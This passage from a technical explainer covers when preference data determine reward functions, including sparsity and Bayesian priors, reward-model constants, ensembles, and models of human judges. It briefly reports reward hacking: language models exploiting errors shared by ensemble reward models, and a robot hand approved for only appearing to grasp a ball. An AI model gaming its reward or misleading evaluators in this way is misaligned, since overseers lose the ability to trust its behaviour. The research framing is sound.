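Two dimensions remain free. If we assume that only one reward is nonzero, without knowing which, the solution is unique. When the nonzero reward has value x and is in position j, x = 5 and jx = 15, so j = 3 and the rewards are (0, 0, 5, 0).

The assumption confines the reward to the four coordinate axes, whose union is not a linear space. Each axis gives two equations in one unknown, so most axes contain no solution. More generally, suppose two rewards fit the data and each has at most s nonzero entries. Their difference lies in the null space of A and has at most 2s nonzero entries. If every set of 2s columns of A is linearly independent, this difference must be zero, so at most one such reward fits the data. Here s is 1, and the condition holds because any two of the columns (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 3) and (1, 4) are independent.

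Six suitable scores are enough to find up to three nonzero rewards among 100. One design gives column j the entries 1, j, j², j³, j⁴ and j⁵, since any six columns are then independent. This design would work very poorly with noisy scores, because many of the columns are nearly dependent.

Data can sometimes contradict a sparsity assumption. A second score of 13 would rule out a single nonzero reward, because 13/5 is not a whole number. But true rewards of (0, 2.5, 0, 2.5) would still produce scores of 5 and 15, and the analyst would confidently pick the wrong option as best.

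Finding the sparsest solution can require searching many combinations, so programs often minimise the sum of absolute values instead. That fails in this example because (0, 0, 5, 0) and (0, 2.5, 0, 2.5) both have a sum of 5. Methods that use such shortcuts need stronger conditions than a unique sparsest solution.

### Rewards that seldom change

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, apply these ideas to a soft-optimal agent with a deadline, whose reward can change at every step. One of the paper's two assumptions is that the reward changes as few times as possible.

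The algorithm works backwards from the deadline. It finds the longest final stretch of steps that a single reward function can explain, then starts a new stretch before it. Each check involves solving a system of linear equations. Shehab and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the smallest possible number of reward changes in polynomial time.

The reward chosen for a late stretch doesn't limit how far an earlier one can extend, which could otherwise make such a greedy method fail. The late choice affects the earlier stretch only through the value function at the end of the earlier stretch. If this function changes by δ(s), adding δ(s) to the earlier value functions and δ(s) − γE[δ(s′)] to the earlier reward keeps every equation satisfied and the reward constant over time within the stretch. (The printed proof alters the reward only at the stretch's last step, which would introduce another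 change, but this shift repairs it.) The theorem concerns only the number of changes and doesn't guarantee that the recovered rewards, or the times at which they change, are the true ones.

The experiment used a 5-by-5 grid with five actions, 50 steps and five changes at random times. The researchers measured agreement with the true stretches by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random guesses. The results are averages over ten reward functions:

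| Trajectories | Agreement with true stretches | Changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.88 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 | 0.39 | 1.1 |

The method needs this many trajectories because it estimates every action's probability in every cell at every step. With 200,000 trajectories, each cell gets an average of 8,000 visits at a given step. For an action with a probability of 0.2, the method then allows an error of about 0.14 in the log probability, and some of the true changes in reward were smaller than 0.1. With little data, the method therefore misses real changes because it assumes there are few.

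The paper's other assumption is that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of a few unknown features. If the rewards for each step form the columns of a matrix, this matrix has low rank. Minimising the rank is hard, so the researchers minimise the sum of the singular values instead, with no guarantee that this finds the lowest rank or the true reward. The features are not unique either, since doubling a feature and halving its weights leaves the reward unchanged, so the researchers had to align the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them.

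In the test of this assumption, the true reward had two features, a home cell and a water cell, whose weights drifted over time. The researchers learned a reward in an open grid and used it to predict behaviour in a grid with barriers. Under the predicted policy, the true agent's behaviour had an average log-likelihood of −1.252, close to the −1.250 under the true policy. Two earlier methods scored −1.324 and −1.355, worse than reusing the policy from the open grid (−1.285). Because the true reward had exactly the structure that the method assumes, the test shows how much the assumption can help when it is correct, but not how often it is correct.

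### Priors and smallest-norm solutions

A Bayesian prior gives every reward function a probability before the data arrive. The probability of the data depends on the rewards only through Ar, so no amount of data changes the relative odds that the prior gave two reward functions with the same Ar.

In the earlier example with helpfulness, accuracy and length, unlimited comparisons determine that the weights on accuracy and length add up to 0.6. Suppose the prior for each weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The accuracy weight then has a posterior mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.71, and further comparisons of the same kind leave both unchanged. If the prior standard deviation for length is 0.1 instead, the same data give the accuracy weight a posterior mean of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The added precision comes entirely from the prior belief that length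 hardly matters.

The effect of a prior can also depend on which reward is set to zero by convention. If an analyst sets r(C) = 0 and gives r(A) and r(B) independent priors with variance 1, then r(A) − r(C) has a prior variance of 1 and r(A) − r(B) has a prior variance of 2. Setting r(A) = 0 instead would give a different prior over the same preferences, which could lead to a different choice when there are few comparisons.

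Another common rule is to choose the solution with the smallest norm, √(r₁² + r₂² + …). With exact data, this is the most probable reward under a normal prior with mean zero and equal variances. Gradient descent on squared error also reaches this solution if it starts from zero, because each update is a combination of the rows of A and so never moves along an unresolved direction. For the two scores of 5 and 15, the smallest-norm solution is (0.5, 1, 1.5, 2), which makes the fourth option the best, while the sparse solution favors the third.

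Which reward has the smallest norm also depends on the units of measurement. In the comparison where one response is one unit more accurate and one unit longer, the rule attributes 0.3 of the 0.6 difference to accuracy and 0.3 to length. If length is measured in units a tenth as large, the row changes from (1, 1) to (1, 10), and the rule attributes 0.006 to accuracy and 0.594 to length.

When demonstrations come from an optimal agent, the smallest-norm reward is zero everywhere and therefore useless. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this solution by choosing the compatible reward that maximises the gap in return between the expert and a poor policy, such as a uniformly random one. This rule separates good actions from bad ones but does not measure how much better they are. In the paper's simulations, the true rewards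 were 1.0 for one action and 0.9 for the other. With a single state and an expert who always takes the better action, the rule would choose 1 and 0.

### Testing whether a conclusion depends on an assumption

The row test from the previous section is the quickest way to check whether the data determine a conclusion that is a weighted sum of rewards. An analyst who uses a prior can also widen it along the directions the data leave unresolved and see whether the conclusion changes. In the example where both weights have prior standard deviations of 1, doubling those deviations raises the posterior standard deviation of the accuracy weight from 0.71 to 1.41, but the sum of the two weights remains 0.6.

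Another method is to drop the doubtful assumption, keep only mild ones, and compute the range of possible answers. In the earlier example of a firm deciding whether to enter a market, setting the scrap value to zero gave an estimated entry cost of −0.5. Requiring the entry and fixed costs to be nonnegative rules out that estimate and puts the scrap value between about 0.5 and 120. With a 10% cut in the entry cost, the probability of entry is then between 73.0%, its present value, and 99.8%. The data and the sign restrictions show that the cut does not discourage entry, but any more precise prediction requires a further assumption.

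Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use this approach to re-examine a 2007 study of three export subsidies. The original study assumed, among other things, that fixed costs and scrap values were zero. It found that subsidies for export revenue had the highest net return and subsidies for entry costs the lowest. This ranking still holds under weaker assumptions, but only if scrap values are the same in every state. If they can vary, subsidies for entry costs may have the highest net return. Kalouptsidi and colleagues cite a study of another industry, shipping, that used ship and demolition prices and found large differences in scrap values between states.

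## Reward models for language models

Because people mostly compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt is a separate connected component with its own additive constant.

Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with four responses each, and exact preference probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model.

| | One prompt | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown rewards | 4 | 4,000 |
| Possible comparisons | 6 | 6,000 |
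| Independent comparisons | 3 | 3,000 |
| Free constants | 1 | 1,000 |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the last row as a proposition, though it follows from equation counting alone.

Real datasets contain less information than the table suggests. They typically include only one judgement of any given pair, so a reward model has to use information from similar pairs (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*).

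### When the constants matter

A prompt's constant can't affect which of its responses has the highest reward. It also drops out when developers use the reward model to train a language model. The usual objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model's response probabilities π₀. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the solution as

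π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y the response, β the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding b(x) to every reward for prompt x multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(b(x)/β), so the probabilities stay the same.

Adding a constant b(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x doesn't change how two language models compare, even across many prompts. If each model's total score is Σₓ Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y), the constant raises every score by b(x), because a model's response probabilities for x sum to one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that adding such constants and multiplying all rewards by one positive factor are the only changes that preserve the ranking of all possible models.

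The constants do matter when somebody compares scores across prompts or, as in the three-response example, against a fixed threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives two examples, routing requests between models and blocking unsafe responses, and recommends a separate calibration step for both.

Constants can also change which response a developer picks using an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines. Suppose one model gives responses A and B rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 10 and 12. A cautious developer who takes the lower score for each response gets 1 for A and 0 for B, and picks A. Subtracting 20 from both of the second model's rewards changes the lower scores to −10 for A and −8 for B, so the developer picks B. Averaging avoids this problem, since B is ahead by 0.5 in both cases.

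Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison. With one pair per prompt, the penalty pushes their sum towards zero without changing their difference. With four responses and all six pairs, the penalties add up to the square of the total reward plus twice the sum of the squared rewards, so they also shrink the differences a little. The penalty makes rewards comparable across ensemble members but not across prompts, since two excellent responses to one prompt and two terrible responses to another both average zero.

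### Links between prompts

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the Bradley–Terry model does not require both responses to answer the same prompt. In the example, 999 well-chosen comparisons across prompts would connect all the prompts and raise the rank from 3,000 to 3,999, leaving only one constant undetermined.

The paper also proves that randomly chosen pairs from different prompts produce more correct labels on average than pairs from one prompt. Average quality varies between prompts, so the gaps in reward tend to be larger across prompts, and larger gaps are easier to judge. The proof assumes that accuracy depends only on the size of the gap, and that the rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric distribution with one peak. The first assumption is doubtful for pairs from different prompts, because it may be hard to judge whether a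 poem is better than tax advice, whatever the gap. More correct labels also don't always lead to better estimates. The paper's error bound for reward differences favours pairs whose rewards are fairly close, because a predictable label carries little information.

Most developers rely on the network to link the prompts. In Liu and colleagues' design, a language model turns a prompt and a response into a list of features φ(x, y), and a final layer called the reward head computes a weighted sum of them. The list has 768 features for the small GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA 7B. If the developer trains only the head, the unknowns are these weights instead of the 4,000 rewards. With 768 weights, the 3,000 independent comparisons may determine them all, and therefore all 1,000 constants, even though nobody compared responses across prompts. With 4,096 weights, the comparisons leave at least 1,096 dimensions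 undetermined.

A reward model that uses the same feature weights for every prompt makes an assumption about how rewards compare across prompts. Suppose judges value an extra hundred words at 0.5 within every prompt, and length is the model's only feature. The model then scores a 500-word answer to one prompt 2 points higher than a 100-word answer to another. The comparisons support the 0.5, but the 2-point gap also requires that nothing else about the two prompts affects the reward. If extra words were worth more in stories than in telephone numbers, comparisons within prompts would reveal the error in the shared weight, but they cannot reveal an error in b(x), the constant added to the reward of every answer to prompt x, because any b(x) fits them.

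A feature that describes only the prompt, such as whether it asks a medical question, cancels out of every difference between responses to the same prompt, so comparing those responses cannot determine its weight. Gradient descent on the reward model's head never changes that weight unless the developer adds a penalty on large weights. Without that penalty, the gap in reward between medical and other prompts depends partly on the weight's random starting value.

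Developers usually train the whole network, which changes the features as well, and then no simple count applies.

### Trade-offs between prompts

The data also omit how strongly people prefer one response to another. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B gives slightly better responses to two other prompts, improvements worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far better overall.

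Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always choose the best model from data that record only which response is better. Suppose one model is better on prompt 1 and another is better on prompt 2. Two developers agree on which response to each prompt is better, but one cares more about prompt 1 and the other about prompt 2. They produce identical datasets, so the algorithm picks the same model for both and is wrong for one of them.

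This result concerns missing information about the strength of preferences, rather than unknown constants in the rewards. The table shows two changes to the rewards and what each affects. The log odds are exact values from a Bradley–Terry model with one known temperature for all prompts.

| Change to the rewards | Bare choices | Log odds | Best response to a prompt | Better model overall | Fixed score threshold |
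|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a different constant for each prompt | Same | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| Multiply by a different positive factor for each prompt | Same | Change | Same | Can change | Can change |

Exact log odds would therefore settle the trade-off if the response model were right, but Whitfill and Slocum doubt that it is. How consistently people choose may be a poor guide to how much they care. For example, nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns the two improvements similar values.

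An alternative is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Exact answers give the difference between two rewards in dollars, so they supply the same 3,000 independent equations as exact log odds and leave the same 1,000 constants undetermined. The method assumes that a dollar has the same value on every prompt.

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgements. The labellers reported taking about 6–10% longer per item than for plain choices. Rewards learned from the payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than rewards learned from choices. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley–Terry model because they don't follow a logistic distribution. This is weak evidence because the model specifies the distribution of labellers' errors, not how true differences vary from pair to pair.

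They then compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model, with a version that fits the payments. In one experiment, labellers gave feedback on three prompts and said which of two models they preferred overall. The payment version favoured a model at least as good as the other in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the payment version did so 92% of the time and DPO 33%.

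In full training runs, the method trained on payments and DPO produced the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. Weighting each case by the stated payment widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%, though this measure favours the method trained on payments. DPO did better on differences in style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, which measures wins against GPT-4, the method trained on payments won 5.9% of contests and DPO won 3.8%. The payments were hypothetical, and people may name sums they wouldn't pay.

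### Models trained on the same comparisons

If the data leave part of the reward undetermined, the result depends on the training procedure and may differ between runs. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with T5, an early language model. They pretrained five copies at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed. For each of three tasks, they then trained five reward models from every copy, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 per task and size. Two tasks used human comparisons, one of summaries and the other of assistant responses. The third used labels for whether one text supports another.

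The 25 largest reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on assistant responses, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time, at every model size. Training a language model against one of the reward models increased the disagreement, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original language model was weak.

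Constants added to the reward can't explain these results, because they don't change the order of responses to the same prompt. Equal accuracy doesn't establish that two models agree, since each can rank 70% of pairs correctly and be wrong about different ones.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, removed one source of variation by giving ten reward heads the same features. They trained a reward model based on Gemma-2B-IT, attached nine more heads, froze everything else and continued training the heads on the same comparisons. They then tested the heads on four datasets from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. The variance of the ten scores for a preferred response averaged more than 4 in every dataset. Constant offsets between heads could have produced this variance, but the gap between preferred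 and rejected responses also varied substantially from head to head.

Banerjee and colleagues attribute the spread among the ten heads to limited data and random optimisation. Each head has 2,048 weights, and the data contained tens of thousands of comparisons. If the feature differences span all 2,048 dimensions, and no set of weights predicts every answer correctly, then exactly one set of weights fits best, and fully trained heads would agree. But training lasted only half a pass through the data, at a learning rate of 0.00001. With the optimiser they used, 2,060 steps at that rate can move a weight by roughly 0.02 at most, which is about the usual size of a random starting weight in such a layer, so much of the spread may be left over from differences in the starting weights.

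Longer training would help separate the two causes. An analyst could also apply the row test to a new pair of responses. If the pair passes, fully trained heads must agree on it, so any remaining disagreement comes from the optimisation.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared different base models instead of different seeds. They examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, using 54 prompts that call for a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and ranked possible answers by reward. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. In an earlier test, two reward models that one developer had trained on the same comparisons gave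 their highest scores to "Freedom" (Llama) and "Love" (Gemma).

The same difference appears in the base models before any reward training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that 21 pairs of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models assigned to the two words, and the Llama model leaned towards "Freedom" in every pair. The gap generally grew with model size. When the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the difference between base models appeared again, and it persisted when they varied the source and amount of preference data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related effect: reward models slightly but statistically significantly favour text from their own base model, even when the reward models are separated by training data.

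These comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, so constants added to the reward can't explain them either. The preference data probably contain little information about one-word answers to such questions, and the features inherited from the base model determine what the data leave undetermined. The Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models date from 2024, so the particular preferences may not carry over to current systems, but the mechanism doesn't depend on those preferences.

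Reward models can agree even when the data do not determine the reward. In the earlier example with two scores and four unknown rewards, gradient descent from zero gives (0.5, 1, 1.5, 2) on every run, although the scores leave two dimensions of the reward undetermined. Models that share pretraining, features or a penalty can likewise agree because of what they share.

Reward models can share mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better than single reward models, and that ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked better than those that differed only in later training. But no ensemble stopped language models from exploiting errors common to all its members. Summaries became too short when models were rewarded for factual consistency and too long when they were rewarded for quality, and assistants overused formulaic layouts.

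### Absolute judgements of single responses

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proposes absolute judgements as one remedy. It models a response's value to a randomly chosen judge as normally distributed with mean r and standard deviation s. Each response has two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, which record whether its value exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂.

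Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of a yes, and z₁ and z₂ the corresponding points on the standard normal curve. Then z₁ = (r − τ₁)/s and z₂ = (r − τ₂)/s. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 69% of judges put a response above the first and 31% put it above the second, then z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.5, so the average is r = 0.5 and the spread is s = 1. If the shares for another response are 60% and 40%, r is still 0.5 but s is about 2. Judges comparing the two responses directly would split 50–50, which would reveal neither the value of the shared average nor the difference in spread.

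Exact anchor probabilities for every response determine all the means and standard deviations without any comparisons. They also determine the constant for each prompt, provided the thresholds mean the same thing on every prompt. If judges are instead more willing to call an answer "good" when the question is hard, their standards vary with the prompt and the constants remain unknown.

The researchers trained reward models on four datasets in which annotators, or in one case other reward models, often disagreed. Among 3-billion-parameter Llama models trained on the MultiPref dataset, a Bradley–Terry model reached 71.7% accuracy on RewardBench, a model that learned means and spreads without anchors reached 73.2%, and models with anchors reached between 78.4% and 82.1%. But on PPE-P, a second benchmark, two of the anchored models trained on MultiPref scored 56.3% and 58.2%, below the Bradley–Terry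 model's 59.3%. Anchors also improved results in selecting the best of several responses and in training a language model, as scored by a larger reward model.

These experiments don't show that identification caused the improvement, because the baselines didn't receive the extra information in the anchors, which came from another reward model or from DeepSeek-V4 models acting as judges. A reward model trained on comparisons is an odd source of absolute judgements, because its scores contain arbitrary constants. Each source gave a response a single score, which the researchers converted into two labels. These labels don't measure how much people differ about the response, so any information about human disagreement had to come from the comparisons. A simulation with known true values is better evidence for the theory, because the method recovered both the means and the spreads.

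### Signals of preference strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers the strength of preferences from information that annotation already produces, such as how quickly somebody answers or how many annotators agree. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, but some people are faster than others. The method therefore groups comparisons, for example by annotator, and uses only the order of the response times within each group.

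The reward model then learns to reproduce this order. Let the gap g of a comparison be the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. A comparison takes first place with probability proportional to exp(g), one of the remaining comparisons takes second place by the same rule, and so on. An artificial item with a gap of 0 is placed last in the order, which pushes the model to give every preferred response the higher reward. If a group has four comparisons with gaps of 1.7, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, the one with the gap of 1.7 ranks first of the five items with probability 41%. With a single comparison, the probability that it ranks above the artificial item is exp(g)/(exp(g) + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

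In simulations with known rewards, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as the Bradley–Terry model to reach the same performance. Shuffling the response times removed this advantage, so it came from the times themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues also report gains on language data, using agreement between annotators as the signal, and on control tasks with simulated signals.

The order of two gaps gives an inequality such as

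r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D),

where A and B can answer one prompt and C and D another. This is the kind of information that bare choices lack for trade-offs between prompts. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, rankings of comparisons can identify the reward up to a linear transformation. That can't hold if every comparison stays within one prompt, because a prompt's constant cancels from both sides of the inequality.

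Response time may also measure how easy a choice is rather than how much it matters. An annotator can reject a response with an obvious spelling mistake in a second, but may need a minute to find a dangerous dose in a long medical answer. Grouping comparisons by the length and difficulty of the text would reduce this error, but even in texts of the same length, an annotator can spot a trivial mistake as fast as a dangerous one.

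## When the way people answer is also unknown

Every rank in the earlier sections depends on a response model that turns answers or actions into equations. Any unknown feature of that model adds another unknown to those equations, besides the rewards.

Take the three responses again, with log odds of 0.8 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 1.2 for A over C. Suppose judges lean by an unknown amount b towards whichever response they see first, and the first-named response always came first:

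r(A) − r(B) + b = 0.8
r(B) − r(C) + b = 0.4
r(A) − r(C) + b = 1.2

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives b = 0. The system has rank 3 and four unknowns, so only the usual additive constant stays free. But the third equation, which checked the Bradley–Terry model before, is now needed to determine b, so it can no longer serve as a check. Log odds of 0.5 for A over C contradicted the simpler model, but this one fits them with b = 0.7.

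If m exact comparisons connect n items, m − n + 1 of them are spare in this sense, and they can determine at most that many extra unknowns. A few extra unknowns therefore matter little. If each judge has a separate temperature, for example, each adds one unknown but also n − 1 independent log odds, so the data still determine the rewards up to a constant and a scale. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes methods that fit one temperature to all the feedback or vary it between annotators, and criticizes them for not letting the temperature depend on the particular responses.

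### A default tendency for every pair

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* does let the response model vary from pair to pair:

log odds of i over j = η(i, j) + β(i, j) [r(i) − r(j)].

The default η is a tendency to pick one side regardless of its merits, perhaps because its format is familiar. The multiplier β, which can't be negative, measures how closely judges attend to the difference that matters. An even split may mean that two responses are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that few judges notice.

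If every pair can have its own default, any rewards can fit the observed log odds. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 0, 5 and 2. With all multipliers equal to 1, defaults of 5.8 for A over B, −2.6 for B over C and 3.2 for A over C reproduce the observed log odds exactly. In general, n rewards and m pairs give n + m unknowns and m equations. The equations are independent because each contains a default that appears in no other, so n dimensions remain free, one for each reward. Comparing more pairs doesn't reduce this number, because each new pair adds one unknown and one equation.

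The paper also treats the case where all defaults are zero and only the multipliers vary. The count is less useful here because the sign of β matters. Any rewards that agree with the majority on every pair fit, with β equal to the log odds divided by the difference in reward. For example, rewards of 10, 1 and 0 fit as well as 1.2, 0.4 and 0. Exact probabilities are then no more informative than the answers of a noiseless judge, and an even split rules out no rewards, because β may be zero.

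An analyst who fits the Bradley–Terry model anyway can even get the order of the rewards wrong. In the paper's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but attention is much higher for B against C than for the other pairs. If the log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C, the majority prefers the option with the higher true reward in every pair. But with equal numbers of answers for each pair and r(C) = 0, the best fit ranks B above A, with rewards of about 1.11 and 0.98.

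Uneven attention usually produces log odds that don't sum to zero around a loop of comparisons. The paper tested for this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two language models. The votes covered 74 pairs of 32 models, which leaves 43 spare equations. The best-fitting rewards left 4.2% of the weighted sum of squared log odds unexplained, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). The excess is small, and uneven attention may not be the cause, since pooling different prompts and voters can also make the sums nonzero.

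Restrictions on η and β can restore the lost information, but a perfect fit doesn't show that they have. Even if β is the same for every pair, a taste for familiar formats can bias the estimated rewards in a way that can't be detected from the log odds, like the extra half point for long responses in an earlier example.

Interventions are more reliable. If the default depends only on position, showing each pair in both orders reverses its sign, and averaging the two log odds removes it, even if its size varies between pairs. Swapping the order does not remove defaults that come from the content. If giving judges more time or better information raises β without changing η, the log odds move towards the better response, whatever the default was. More attention also reduces the number of answers needed. The paper proves that the number needed to tell which of two responses is better grows at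 least as fast as 1/β² when β is small, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many answers.

### Disagreement between people

Pooled answers don't show whether people disagree with one another or individually waver. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) assume that a person comparing A with B may prefer A, prefer B or have no preference, perhaps because the two seem equal or impossible to compare. In their model, a person with no preference who is forced to choose picks A or B with equal probability.

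For each person, let d be the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B. Three numbers then describe the population: the average of d, written μ; the variance of d between people, written τ; and the average probability of preferring neither, written α. A single anonymous forced choice from each person determines μ, since A wins with probability (1 + μ)/2, but τ and α can take any nonnegative values that satisfy

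α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Three very different populations, for example, all produce a 50–50 split:

| Population | τ | α | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody prefers either | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

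Asking each person the same question twice determines τ. Two different people disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, while one person gives two different answers with probability (1 − d²)/2, and the average gap between these probabilities is τ/2. An option to abstain determines α but not τ, so a designer who wants all three numbers needs both repeated questions and an option to abstain. The designer can then decide whether to average out people's inconsistent answers, personalise for the two camps, or ask a better question.

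The result for repeated questions assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know d. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it for consistency will appear to have a firm preference. It is also generous to assume that people without a preference toss a coin, because a tendency to favour the first option would distort μ as well.

Stable differences between people also affect the reward that pooled comparisons produce. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of reader:

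| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |

If every reader follows the Bradley–Terry model with these rewards, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so a model fitted to the pooled answers ranks it first, even though its average reward is the lowest. The Bradley–Terry model is correct for every individual, and the error comes entirely from leaving out who answered. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. An approximate correction is possible if each comparison comes with another by the same person.

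### Judging what seems to have happened

In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was merely between the ball and the camera. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such approval as a response to what the evaluator believed had happened.

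In their model, each trajectory has a list of true feature strengths, and each observation has a list of the strengths the evaluator believes are present. The evaluator's score is a weighted sum of the believed strengths, and the true return is a sum of the true strengths with the same weights. If we know both lists, we can apply the row test, using the believed strengths as the rows of the constraint matrix. The data determine a trajectory's return if its true strengths are a linear combination of the believed strengths in the observations. Without prior restrictions on the weights, this condition is also necessary.

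One of the paper's examples concerns computer code with four features: vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The scores below are an added illustration.

| Code block | Believed features | True features | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 4 |
| 3 | (0, 3, 0, 2) | (0, 3, 0, 2) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 3 |

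The evaluator has missed a vulnerability in block 4. The believed features have rank 3, so the weight on vulnerabilities can be anything, including a large positive number. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the evaluator sees everything will use the true features. These have rank 4, so the analyst will get a unique answer in which vulnerabilities have a weight of exactly zero.

If we add a fifth block with features (1, 0, 0, 1), and the evaluator notices its vulnerability and scores it −2, the believed features have rank 4. Block 4 shows that validity is worth 3, so the weight on vulnerabilities is −5. The true return of block 4 is therefore −2, although the evaluator gave it 3. The other analyst now has two blocks with identical features and different scores, which at least exposes the mistake.

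Nobody can write down an evaluator's features and beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré prove that a richer model is enough if it can reproduce every combination of returns and scores that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity in the return. A richer model makes the second requirement harder to meet, because its ambiguity is at least as large as the true model's. They suggest building such models from the internal features of large AI systems, but report no experiments.

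### Return or regret

Even an evaluator who sees everything may not base their preferences on returns. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes two short clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and in the other it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher return because only the second includes a penalty, but most people would probably prefer the second.

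The paper proposes that people compare clips by their regret. The regret of taking action a in state s is V(s) − Q(s, a), where V(s) is the best expected return from s and Q(s, a) is the best expected return after taking a first. The regret of a clip is the sum of the regrets of its steps. Optimal actions have zero regret and all others have positive regret, so these comparisons determine the optimal policies, whether or not the answers are noisy.

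Suppose judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, clips can start anywhere, and there are 18 states and 5 actions. If the judges compare returns, their answers give 89 independent constraints on the 90 rewards, leaving only an additive constant undetermined. If they compare regret, their answers reveal all 90 regrets, but at least one regret in each state is zero, so the regrets contain only 72 free numbers. The other 18 dimensions of the reward function are potential shaping, which demonstrations from a soft-optimal agent also leave undetermined.

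Comparisons of returns therefore provide more information about the reward, but they can't determine a constant added to every step's reward, and that constant can change the best policy. Suppose each step towards a goal has a reward of −1 and the episode ends at the goal. Adding 2 to the reward of every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, but the agent now gains 1 per step, so its best policy is never to reach the goal. In the paper's grid worlds where episodes could end early, learning from returns failed badly without a workaround. If every episode has the same length, the constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

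Return-based comparisons also do not determine the optimal policy when judges are noiseless, as the gamble showed, or when clips last one step and the discount factor is unknown. For example, someone who can have a reward of 1 now or 1.5 at the next step should take the first if γ is 0.5 and wait if γ is 0.9, but one-step comparisons are the same for both values of γ.

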